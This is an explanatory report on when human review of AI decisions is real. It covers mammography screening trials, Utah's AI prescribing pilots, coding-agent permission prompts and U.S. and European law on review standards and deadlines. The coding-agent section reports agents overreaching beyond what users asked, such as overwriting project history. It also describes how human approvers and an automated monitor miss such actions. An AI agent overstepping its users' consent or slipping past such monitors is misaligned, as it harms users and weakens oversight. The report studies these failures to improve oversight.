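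Once the checkers find an error, the rule no longer applies and the agency needs an ordinary estimate with a margin of error. Six errors in 300 cases would suggest a rate of 2%, with a plausible range from roughly 0.7% to 4.3%. An overall rate can also hide a high error rate in a small group. If 5% of claimants have a foreign tax record, a sample of 300 will include about 15 of them, and finding no errors in those 15 cases only puts the group's error rate below about 20%. The agency would have to sample more of that group to get a useful estimate.

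### One reader or two

The strongest evidence on routing comes from breast cancer screening. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. MASAI, a Swedish trial run from Lund University, tested whether an AI could decide which mammograms need a second reader. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a Norwegian study of the same software, reports that examinations with scores of 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those with a score of 10 went to two. The AI also helped the radiologists with detection. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

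The trial randomised 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022, and its first analysis covered 80,033 of them. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, radiologists with AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 under standard reading, a difference just short of statistical significance. They called back 2.2% of women for more tests, compared with 2.0% under standard reading, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that in a later analysis, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, an increase of 29%. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

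The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due (or within two years). The trial used this outcome because the number of cancers found at screening leaves out those that a lone reader missed, so finding more cancers doesn't establish that it was safe to drop the second reader for most women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported the final results in January.

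| Outcome | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer who got a normal result) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |

The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new method if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher than under standard reading. The rate was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the method met this criterion. The trial doesn't prove that the method reduces interval cancers, since the data are also compatible with a small increase. The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant.

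The figures don't show how much the women benefited from the extra detections. With AI, radiologists found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. So most of the extra cancers would not have been diagnosed within two years without AI. Some would presumably have been found at the next screening, when they might have been harder to treat, and others might never have caused harm. The European Cancer Prevention Organization's experts think the benefit is real, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Results from later screening rounds would help to resolve the question.

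MASAI is good evidence for using an AI score to decide how much human attention a case gets. It is much weaker evidence for leaving some cases unreviewed, because a radiologist still read every mammogram. At the benefits agency, no one reads the 800 claims the AI is confident about. The AI in the trial also both routed mammograms and helped with detection, so the improvement can't be divided between the two.

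The Norwegian study shows why the single reader may matter. The newer version of the software gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 44.5% of interval cancers. Under the MASAI rule, more than half of the interval cancers would have gone to one reader. The older version, which MASAI used, gave the top score to fewer of the cancers found at screening but to about the same share of interval cancers (45.0%), so the upgrade helped only with cancers that radiologists were already finding. Some interval cancers aren't visible at screening, so no routing rule could find them all. Still, radiologists had passed all of these examinations as normal, and a top score for 45% of them might have prompted a useful second look.

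### Loosening review in Utah

An organisation can also base review on its experience with the system, checking every case at first and fewer as evidence builds up. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) describes how Utah is doing this with Nolla Health's acne prescriptions. Patients send photographs and a medical history through an app, and the AI scores the severity of their acne. Doctors stay in the loop for the first 100 prescriptions. From then until the 500th, the AI issues prescriptions and doctors review them afterwards. After that, doctors check only a sample.

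According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, two independent physicians must approve every prescription in the first stage. To move on, the AI must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and must not miss any "hard stop", a condition that requires it to block the prescription or hand over the case. Physicians then review prescriptions weekly, and in the final stage they audit at least 10% each month. The office expects this evidence to cover hundreds of cases, but the first phase covers only 100.

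A hundred cases would be a weak test of 95% agreement. An AI whose true rate of disagreement with physicians was 7% would have about a 29% chance of passing, because 5 or fewer disagreements in 100 cases would be enough to pass. Finding no missed hard stops in 100 prescriptions would put the rate of such misses below about 3% of prescriptions, and finding none in 500 would put it below 0.6%. Even 500 prescriptions would be a weak test of the hard stops if few of the patients triggered one. Seeded cases would show more quickly whether the AI stops when a patient is pregnant.

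The state also limits the harm a mistake could do. Nolla's AI can prescribe only topical treatments, and it can't treat minors, people who are pregnant or breastfeeding, or people with severe acne. Patients can ask for a free consultation with a physician at any time. Physicians must immediately review every case with a reported adverse event or a clinical disagreement. A severe adverse event or critical system failure returns the whole system to full physician review. Without this last rule, oversight could only loosen, and it would still be based on evidence from the first few hundred patients even after something had changed.

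Utah's other pilots set different bars. In a pilot with Legion Health, which renews psychiatric prescriptions, a physician reviews the first 250 requests before renewal, and the physician and the AI must agree more than 98% of the time, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Physicians review the next 1,000 after renewal, with a bar of 99%, and then a monthly random sample. The bar for new acne prescriptions is lower, even though the office considers starting a treatment more demanding than renewing one. The lower bar may be justified because several creams can be reasonable for the same patient, so two doctors may differ without either being wrong, and a poor choice of cream usually does less harm than a mistake with an antidepressant.

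The rate at which physicians agree with an AI is hard to interpret without knowing how often physicians agree with one another. In early data from the Doctronic renewal pilot, clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, according to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*. The state also judged the system generally overcautious.

The Doctronic pilot has since corrected a flaw in its rule for ending full review. Full review was originally due to end after 250 prescriptions in total, across a list of nearly 200 medications. Common drugs could have made up nearly all of those prescriptions, and rare ones would have lost their review after one or two cases. Now full review ends for each group of medications only after that group reaches 250 prescriptions and the state approves the change. About three months after launch, a practitioner still had to authorise every request,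 and nobody had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

Doctors have also disputed who should decide when to loosen review. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot immediately because the state had gone ahead without consulting the board. The board now has a working group that discusses proposals with the office.

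### AI agents that ask permission

An AI agent is a system that can take actions, such as running code or sending messages. Many agents ask their user for permission before they act, so the user becomes a reviewer who may face dozens or hundreds of requests a day. Most of what is known about these requests comes from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code and has a commercial interest in letting it work without interruption.

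Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate isn't in itself a sign of carelessness. If 99% of commands are safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them.

To test whether people were paying attention, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose, so developers protecting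 a real project may do better.

The catch rate declines over a session, so each extra request makes the others less useful. Under the cost rule, a fall in the catch rate from 17% to 5% more than triples the chance of error needed to justify a review. Hembree (2026) reports in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* that Eric Brandwine, a senior security engineer at Amazon, describes the same decline in quality among people who approve agents' actions. Hembree points out that Amazon, too, would benefit commercially from removing human checkpoints.

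Developers can reduce the number of approval requests by sorting actions by whether the user can undo them. In the automatic mode that Anthropic described in March, Claude Code can read files and search text without asking, since neither changes anything. It can also edit files inside the user's project, because version control keeps the earlier copies. Other actions, including most shell commands and changes to files elsewhere, go to an automated check. Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, also finds that only a small share of actions need to reach its check, because many others are on lists of permitted commands or run in isolated test environments.

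Irreversible actions seem to be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions that customers' agents took using Anthropic's models, and classified 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If only those needed a person's approval, an agent that took 1,000 actions would ask about 8 times. The figure is rough because Claude classified the actions without knowing everything about the customers' systems. In the same data, 73% of actions appeared to have a human involved in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex, whereas routing by difficulty would involve people more often in the complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

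The automated check has two stages. A fast filter looks at each action and leans towards blocking it. In tests on Anthropic staff's real use, the filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of those where the agent had overreached. A slower stage then reconsiders whatever the filter flagged. Adding this stage cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% of harmless actions but raised the share of missed overreaching actions to 17%. The 17% figure rests on only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a piece of work hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

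When the check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. It goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic made this mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans in August 2026, and announced in October that it would do the same in most of its Claude apps.

In the experiment with paid testers, the check blocked 800 dangerous commands that a person had approved, and people blocked 6 that the check allowed. Requiring both to approve every command would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic also found that, among real sessions its safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in automatic mode. That comparison is weaker evidence, because users chose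 their own mode, possibly to suit the task.

People may be more useful reviewing an agent's plan than its individual commands. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents. Some of these rejections will be matters of taste, and the figure doesn't measure how many bad plans users approve. But users are asked to review plans far less often than commands, and they can judge a plan against what they wanted. Experienced users also seem to move from approving actions towards monitoring them. They let Claude Code run without approvals in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users, but they interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%.

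For high-stakes changes to production systems, the live systems that customers depend on, Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves.

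## When does the law treat a human review as real?

Several laws apply their rules on automated decisions only if no person played a genuine part in the decision. Suppose the benefits agency's AI refuses the hotel cleaner's claim and an officer clicks "confirm" without opening the file. If that click made the refusal a human decision, the agency could avoid the rules by having staff spend a few seconds on each claim. Courts, regulators and lawmakers have therefore had to work out what separates a real reviewer from a nominal one.

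### Token reviewers under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, as refusing a welfare benefit clearly does. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, if legislation authorises them or if the person has explicitly consented. Even then it must provide safeguards, which for decisions based on a contract or consent include the right to have a human intervene, to give one's own side and to contest the result.

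Under guidelines the EU's data protection authorities finalised in 2018, an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. A decision is still "solely" automated if staff routinely apply the machine's result without influencing it. The authorities thereby rejected a literal reading of "solely", which would let one click take a decision outside the article. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. In its guidance on AI, the UK regulator similarly expects reviewers to weigh up and interpret a recommendation, and to take other factors into account.

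The EU Court of Justice ruled on a different way around Article 22 in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a loan applicant a poor score, and a bank had refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise nobody would have had to explain the refusal properly, because the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had worked out the score, and SCHUFA, which did, would have had no duty under Article 22.

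Having a person make the final decision is therefore not enough if that person mostly follows the score. The court didn't say how much reliance is too much, though the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. A percentage wouldn't settle the question. If officers' decisions match a contractor's score in 95% of claims, they may be copying it, or the score may be good and they may be reaching the same answer from the file. Telling the difference requires knowing what the officers would have decided without the score.

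### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered a case involving reviewers of this kind. Uber had shut several drivers out of its app after its software flagged suspected fraud. Uber said that employees on a specialist risk team in Kraków had looked at the cases, and that two of them had to agree before it deactivated an account. In 2021 a lower court had accepted that the decisions were not solely automated.

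The appeal court disagreed, because Uber had not shown that its employees' role was much more than symbolic. Uber had not established the employees' qualifications and knowledge, and nobody had discussed the accusations with the drivers in person. In October 2023 the district court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply with the ruling.

The two courts reached opposite conclusions about the same reviewers, largely because the appeal court wanted evidence of what the reviewers had done. That approach seems right, because drivers can't see how Uber's risk team works and would nearly always lose if they had to prove that a review was only a formality. Requiring two people to agree also doesn't help much if both only glance at the same fraud flag.

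### The UK's new articles

In February 2026 the UK replaced its own version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. The article doesn't list the authority, training or information a reviewer needs. Article 22D lets ministers make regulations that treat particular kinds of involvement as meaningful or not. Such regulations could give organisations some certainty, but a government could also use them to approve a cursory review.

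The test also matters less under the new articles. Article 22B keeps a general restriction only on solely automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. An organisation may automate other significant decisions if it follows the safeguards in Article 22C, which require it to inform people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

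So a British version of the agency could let its AI alone refuse the cleaner's housing benefit, provided the cleaner could then ask for a person to review the decision. A disability benefit that depends on medical records would need meaningful human involvement or one of the exceptions. The agency would therefore gain more from passing off a nominal review as a real one in the disability case, because it would evade the restriction on decisions made by AI alone. In the housing case it would avoid only the safeguards, but the cleaner would lose the right to have a person look at the payslips.

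### California's three conditions

California's regulations on automated decision-making take effect on 1 January 2027. They cover a system only if it substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) lists the three conditions for human involvement. The reviewer must understand what the output means and how to use it, examine it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on what they find.

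The second condition rules out the officer who only clicks "confirm". If a lender's staff meet all three conditions, however, the regulations don't apply to its system. The lender then doesn't have to tell applicants about the system beforehand or give them access to information about how the system used their data. It also doesn't have to offer either a way to opt out or an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. A lender can therefore either pay for real reviewers or give applicants these rights, so it has a strong reason to describe its reviewers as real whether or not they are.

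The regulations apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue or handling the personal information of 100,000 consumers or households. Businesses do not have to offer an opt-out or appeal for some hiring and admissions tools if those tools only assess ability and do not discriminate unlawfully.

### What Colorado means by meaningful review

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* has a wider reach and a more detailed test. It replaced a 2024 act that never took effect, and it applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 about education, jobs, housing, finance, insurance, health care and essential public services, including benefits. The law covers a system if its output "materially influences" one of these decisions, which means the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. As in California,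 having a human decision maker doesn't automatically take the system outside the law.

After an adverse decision, the person affected can ask for "meaningful human review". The statute requires a designated reviewer who:

- has authority to approve, modify or override the decision
- considers the relevant primary evidence that is available
- has had training in how to conduct the review
- does not default to the system's output
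- has enough information to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations, the categories of data that went into it and the main factors behind it

For the cleaner, primary evidence would be a payslip or a letter from the former employer, not the AI's summary of the tax records. It is less clear what counts as "available", since the letter may not be in the file but the reviewer could get it with a phone call. The requirement not to default to the output is the hardest to apply because it concerns how the reviewer thinks, and the recorded result is the same whether the reviewer agreed with the AI after careful work or out of habit.

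The law has some large exceptions. It treats many insurers as compliant if they are subject to a separate Colorado law on algorithms, and it exempts most health-care decisions by organisations covered by the federal health privacy law. It also excludes activities related to fraud prevention, so a system such as Michigan's MIDAS might be exempt from the review requirement.

### "To the extent commercially reasonable"

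A Colorado company has to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The statute doesn't define the phrase, but in August 2026 the Attorney General's office proposed a definition in the Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*. Under it, companies would weigh seven factors: the type of review, the size of the harm, whether the harm is reversible, the value of looking at the evidence, the company's size and capacity, the cost and feasibility of the review, and whether qualified reviewers are available. This test is similar to the cost rule for routing cases, but it also considers the company's own resources.

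Under the August draft, the company bears the burden of showing that a review would be unreasonable. A review is presumed reasonable if the decision severely and irreversibly denies a basic human need. The company can then refuse only if the review is technically or financially impossible or couldn't change the outcome.

The draft's examples show how much the required work can vary. In one, a property company declines to renew a tenant's lease after software predicts that the tenant won't pay rent. The tenant's record lists violations of the rental agreement but omits the finding that the tenant was not at fault. Rerunning the software would be pointless, so a person must look at the tenant's evidence. In another, a shop's software refuses a customer a credit card. The reviewer checks that the software worked as designed, sees that the customer's credit score was below the limit and confirms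 the refusal without examining the underlying evidence.

The credit card example seems to conflict with the statute, which requires the reviewer to consider available primary evidence. If the credit score was based on someone else's unpaid debt, the refusal would be wrong even though the software worked correctly. The customer could request a correction to the data, but would first have to discover the mistake.

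The same draft includes rules to protect the reviewer from pressure. Where feasible, the reviewer should be neither the original decision maker nor that person's subordinate. Senior managers may not steer the result, and the company must shield the reviewer from retaliation. The draft also counts a full reversal as a sign that the review was meaningful. This is a weaker idea, because a careless reviewer can reverse a correct decision.

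The Attorney General adopted revised rules on 19 November 2026. According to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), the rules specify when a company may decline a request for human review and cover decisions about existing loans and debts as well as new lending.

### A score that the manager has seen

The adopted rules contain a presumption about the first decision, before anybody asks for a review. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes the text and explains what it means for recruiters. If software produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person, and the employer looks at it before or during the decision, the rules presume that it materially influenced the result. The employer can rebut this with evidence that the decision maker:

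- independently reviewed substantial information other than the output
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so
- had the authority to carry out their own review
- had expertise in the subject

Evidence that the employer has made a decision inconsistent with the output also counts.

In the rules' example, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the scores, but evidence that the manager held the interviews and read the work samples will probably rebut it. A manager who simply hires the top-ranked candidate can't rebut it.

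This evidence has to cover the people who were turned down. The August draft describes an employer whose software picks 10 of 87 applicants for interview. Even if a manager interviews all ten carefully, the interviews are not evidence that anyone independently reviewed the other 77. The rule also gives employers a reason to have managers record their own assessments before they see the score, because that record would be good evidence of independence.

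Disagreement with the machine is much weaker evidence. In the earlier example, the benefits agency's reviewers override 49 of 1,000 outputs and correct 30 of the AI's 50 errors. An officer who overrode 49 claims at random would have the same override rate but correct only two or three errors. An employer could also keep a few disagreements on file to show regulators. If reviewers never override the system in thousands of cases, that is more informative, since very few systems are that accurate.

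If somebody asks for a review after a decision, the rules set deadlines and say that AI "may not assist" in it. Without this ban, a company could have a second model write the reviewer's reasons for upholding the first model's decision. However, the August draft bars assistance from "ADMT" (automated decision-making technology), and the statute excludes from that term tools that people use solely to summarise, organise, translate or draft material for human review of administrative processing. A reviewer might therefore still be able to read an AI's summary of the cleaner's file. If the summary left out the letter about the lost job, even a conscientious reviewer could miss it.

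### Objections and the xAI lawsuit

Business groups objected to both the presumption and the timetable. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce's response to an October draft, asked the Attorney General to narrow the presumption to the statutory standard. The Chamber has a point, because the statute requires the output to affect the outcome, and a manager can see a score and ignore it. But the statute expressly allows the Attorney General to adopt presumptions, and the employer holds nearly all the evidence about what its manager did. Without a presumption, a rejected applicant or the state would face the same difficulty as Uber's drivers.

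The Chamber also wanted at least twelve months between publication of the final rules and the start of the duties, or otherwise a grace period or staged deadlines. The Attorney General had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw notes that this offer doesn't bind anyone later. Companies have known the statute's main requirements since May but received the adopted evidence rules only six weeks before the start date. At the hearing on 26 October, banking and technology groups also complained of conflicts with existing law, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

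Consumer groups wanted stronger rules. The privacy organisation EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay submitted joint comments for the hearing, where an EPIC lawyer also testified. They had commented in July on how regulators should define "materially influence".

For now, nobody is enforcing the law. The AI company xAI sued over the 2024 act in April 2026, and the Attorney General agreed on 27 April to a stay of enforcement, according to Tech Jack Solutions. The legislature then replaced the act, but the stay remains in place. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, described enforcement as suspended in October. Staney reported on 3 December that enforcement would stay on hold until two weeks after the judge rules, and that the rules were adopted but not yet final. The statute still takes effect on 1 January.

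Even without the lawsuit, enforcement would be limited. Only the Attorney General can act on violations of the review requirement, and people who were refused a proper review get no new right to sue. If a violation can be fixed, the company normally has 60 days to do so, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the first budget year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee.

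### What an outsider could check

The table compares what each test requires of the reviewer. The EU row reflects the 2018 guidelines. Colorado has two rows because its requirements differ for the person who first made a decision and the reviewer who reconsiders it.

| Test | Authority | Competence | Information | Time | Independence from the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 22 | Can change the decision | Competent to change it | All relevant data | Not specified | Must actually influence the result |
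| UK, Article 22A | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | "Meaningful" involvement; extent of profiling counts |
| California | Can make or change the decision | Can interpret and use the output | Output and other relevant information | Not specified | Must analyse, then decide on that basis |
| Colorado, review on request | Can approve, modify or override | Trained for the review | Primary evidence; how the output came about | Not specified | No defaulting to the output; no AI assistance |
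| Colorado, rebutting the presumption | Can carry out own review | Expertise in the subject | Substantial information besides the output | Time reasonably necessary | Independent review; past disagreement helps |

Time is the easiest of these to check, although only one of the tests mentions it. If the agency's log showed one officer confirming 300 refusals in an eight-hour day, that would be an average of 96 seconds each, too little to read a disputed file and phone an employer. Long gaps between decisions are weaker evidence that a review was real, because an officer can leave a file open while at lunch.

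An outsider with access to the agency's records could also check the officer's training and formal authority, and which documents the officer opened. Colorado's August draft would require companies to keep most of this information for each review, including timestamps, the evidence available and a written justification. An officer may have formal authority to override the AI but a manager who complains whenever they do, so the outsider would want to interview officers too.

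The cleaner could check much less. Under the draft, the response to a request for review must give reasons specific to the evidence, so a letter that never mentioned the lost job would suggest that nobody had considered it. But the cleaner couldn't tell from a well-written letter whether the officer had reached a view first or had found reasons for the AI's answer afterwards. Even an inspector with every log would struggle to tell, unless the agency had recorded the officer's view before showing the AI's output or had tested officers on cases where the AI was known to be wrong.

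## How quickly must a review be finished, and how is that tracked?

The hotel cleaner still owes rent while waiting for someone to review the refused housing benefit. Even a thorough review does little good if it ends after an eviction, so some laws set a deadline for the reviewer. Some deadlines apply only to automated decisions, and others to every decision of a certain kind, whether or not anyone used AI.

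### Colorado's 45 days

Colorado's law covers technology that materially influences a consequential decision, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. If an officer refused a claim without such technology, none of the law's deadlines would apply.

Staney sets out the deadlines in the rules adopted in November 2026. After an adverse decision, the company has 30 days to tell the person what part the system played. It has 15 days to answer a request for more information. If the person asks for human review, the company must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45 days.

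The August draft from the Colorado Department of Law had the same 10-day and 45-day limits and counted both from the day the company received the request. The first reply had to explain how the company would handle the request, so an automatic receipt would not have been enough. The draft used "business days" for a different limit and plain "days" for these two, which suggests that weekends count.

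In the draft's lease example, the waits could add up to 120 days. The tenant first asks for the data behind the decision, finds that the data omit the outcome of an investigation, and only then asks for a review. The company could take 30 days to send the notice, 45 to supply the data and 45 to finish the review. The tenant could save time by asking for a review at once, but would not yet know what to contest.

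An October draft gave the company 15 days to say who held the relevant data, if someone else did. Crenshaw, on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, asked for 45 days because companies may struggle to trace data through all their suppliers.

### Deadlines in the EU

The GDPR gives organisations one month to tell people what they have done about a request under Article 22, including a request for a human to intervene in a solely automated decision. They can take two more months if requests are complex or numerous.

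The EU's directive on platform work, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, sets a shorter deadline for reviews requested by workers such as Uber's drivers. A worker can ask a platform to review a decision that an automated system made or supported, such as closing an account. The platform must reply in writing, with reasons, within two weeks.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, sets no numerical deadline for reviews. Users can complain when a platform removes a post or suspends an account, and people who reported a post can complain if the platform leaves it up. The platform must handle complaints in a "timely" manner, under the supervision of qualified staff and not solely by automated means. Small companies are generally exempt.

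Unlike Colorado's law, the act gives users the same right to complain whether a person or a machine took down the post. It also allows software to help review a complaint as long as it doesn't decide it alone, while under Colorado's rules AI may not assist.

### Deadlines for American health insurers

Many American insurers require prior authorisation, which means they decide whether to pay for a treatment before the patient receives it. Since 1 January 2026, a federal rule has required many of them to decide urgent requests within 72 hours and other requests within seven calendar days. The rule covers Medicaid, public insurance for people on low incomes, and Medicare Advantage, the private plans that provide Medicare coverage. It doesn't cover drugs or most employer-provided insurance.

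These limits apply to the insurer's first decision, whether or not it uses AI. If software recommends a refusal and a clinician has to make the final decision, the clinician must do so within the same seven days.

| Rule | Does it depend on AI? | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado's adopted rules | Yes | Confirm a review request in 10 days, finish in 45 |
| GDPR | Yes, a solely automated decision | One month, with up to two more |
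| EU platform work directive | Yes | Two weeks for a reasoned reply |
| EU Digital Services Act | No, but AI alone can't decide a complaint | "Timely" |
| US prior authorisation rule | No | 72 hours if urgent, otherwise seven days |

### What insurers and platforms publish

The federal rule also requires insurers to publish prior authorisation figures each year. The first set was due by 31 March 2026 and covered 2025, before the seven-day limit began, so it can't show whether insurers are meeting that limit. Figures for 2026 are due by 31 March 2027.

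Insurers must publish the average and median time they took to decide, along with the shares of requests they approved, refused and approved after an appeal. They don't have to publish the share they decided on time. If the median is three days, nearly half the requests could still have taken more than seven days.

The average gives a rough upper limit on the share of late requests. If requests took two days on average, at most 2/7 of them, or 29%, can have taken seven days or longer, because a larger share would by itself push the average above two days. The true share may be far smaller.

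Automation makes overall medians even less informative. Suppose an insurer's AI approves 700 of 1,000 requests within a minute, and clinicians take nine days to decide each of the other 300. The median time is under a minute and the average is 2.7 days, yet every case that went to a person was late. An insurer that wants to show how well its human review works should publish times for those cases separately.

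Medicare Advantage appeals suggest that an insurer can meet its deadlines while refusing a good deal of care that it should have covered. Insurers refused 3.2 million requests in 2023, according to KFF, a health research organisation. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of these refusals, and insurers fully or partly overturned 81.7% of the ones appealed. People probably appeal their strongest cases, so that rate can't be applied to the 88% of refusals that nobody appealed.

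Under the Digital Services Act, platforms publish how many complaints they receive, the median time they take to decide them and how often they reverse their original decisions. The European Commission has reported that platforms reversed roughly 30% of the moderation decisions that users challenged through internal complaints. As with insurers, this isn't the error rate for all decisions, because users choose what to challenge. A platform could also reverse more decisions because its moderation got worse or because its complaint staff got better.

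A short median doesn't guarantee that a person reviewed the complaint. If a platform typically answered complaints within a minute, its staff probably didn't read many of them. The median also covers only complaints that the platform has decided, so those it never answers don't lengthen it.

### When the clock starts and stops

Suppose the cleaner asks the benefits agency for a review on 1 March. A reviewer opens the file on 8 March and asks for a letter from the former employer on 10 March. The letter arrives on 24 March. The reviewer grants the claim on 20 April, and the money arrives on 4 May. Whether the agency met a 45-day limit depends on which of these days it counts.

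| What the agency counts | Days | Within 45 days? |
|---|---|---|
| Request to payment | 64 | No |
| Request to decision | 50 | No |
| Opening the file to decision | 43 | Yes |
| Request to decision, leaving out the wait for the letter | 36 | Yes |

The clock should start when the request arrives, because the cleaner is already waiting, and stop when the agency tells the cleaner the result. If it starts when a reviewer opens the file, the agency can let requests sit for months without missing a deadline. Colorado's August draft avoids this by requiring the company to finish the review and respond within 45 days of receiving the request. The agency should also track the date of payment, because a cleaner who wins a review can't use the money for rent until it arrives.

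It is harder to judge whether the clock should pause while a reviewer waits for a document. Blaming the reviewer for two weeks spent waiting for a letter seems unfair, and without a pause the reviewer might refuse the claim just to meet the deadline. But the agency could have asked for the letter on 1 March instead of 10 March, and if every request stops the clock, a reviewer who is short of time can ask for one document after another. The agency could allow a single pause of limited length and report waiting times both with and without it. The timing rule in Colorado's draft has no pause.

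Medicare Advantage plans can extend the seven-day deadline by up to 14 days in some circumstances, for instance to get medical evidence that might support approval. Insurers must publish the share of requests they approved after an extension, but this figure leaves out patients who waited longer and were still refused.

An agency can also shorten its recorded times by closing a request for lack of evidence and treating the claimant's next letter as a new request. A 60-day wait then appears as two 30-day waits, both within the limit. The agency can prevent this by linking requests about the same decision and counting from the date of the first one.

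### Setting the targets

A service-level target is the share of reviews that should be finished within a set time, such as 95% within 15 days. The agency could set a different target for each risk tier, but the harm caused by waiting matters as well as the size of the harm from a wrong decision. A pension mistake may cost someone a lot of money over 20 years, yet waiting a month for the correction does little damage. Someone refused a place in a shelter may need an answer the same day.

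The agency might set these targets:

| Type of case | Target | Upper limit for every case |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of eviction or no money for food | 95% in 2 days | 5 days |
| Other refusals and ended benefits | 95% in 15 days | 45 days |
| Small changes to a payment | 90% in 30 days | 45 days |

Someone has to notice which requests are urgent. A Medicare Advantage plan must use the 72-hour limit if a doctor says that waiting could seriously endanger the patient's life, health or ability to recover function. Benefit claimants rarely have a professional to confirm that their request is urgent, so the request form should ask whether they face eviction and by what date.

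The upper limit matters because a percentage target gives staff no reason to finish a case that is already late. Suppose a reviewer has time for one more case today and must choose between a request that has waited 44 days and one that has waited 60. If the target is 45 days, only the first would count as a success. If the reviewer keeps choosing cases that can still meet the target, the oldest case may never get an answer.

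Managers also need to look at more than the median. Suppose two offices have a 45-day limit. The first finishes every review in 25 to 35 days, with a median of 30. The second finishes 60% in 5 days and the other 40%, mostly the complicated ones, in 80 days. Its median is 5 days, so it looks six times as fast, although 40% of its reviews are late and none of the first office's are. Managers would see the problem if they checked the 90th percentile, the time within which an office finishes 90% of its reviews, which is at most 35 days in the first office and 80 in the second.

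### 95% or 80%?

The most common mistake in measuring whether reviews meet their deadlines is to count only finished cases. Suppose the agency has received 100 requests for review, each with a 45-day limit.

| Status | On time or not yet due | Late | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Open | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 81 | 19 | 100 |

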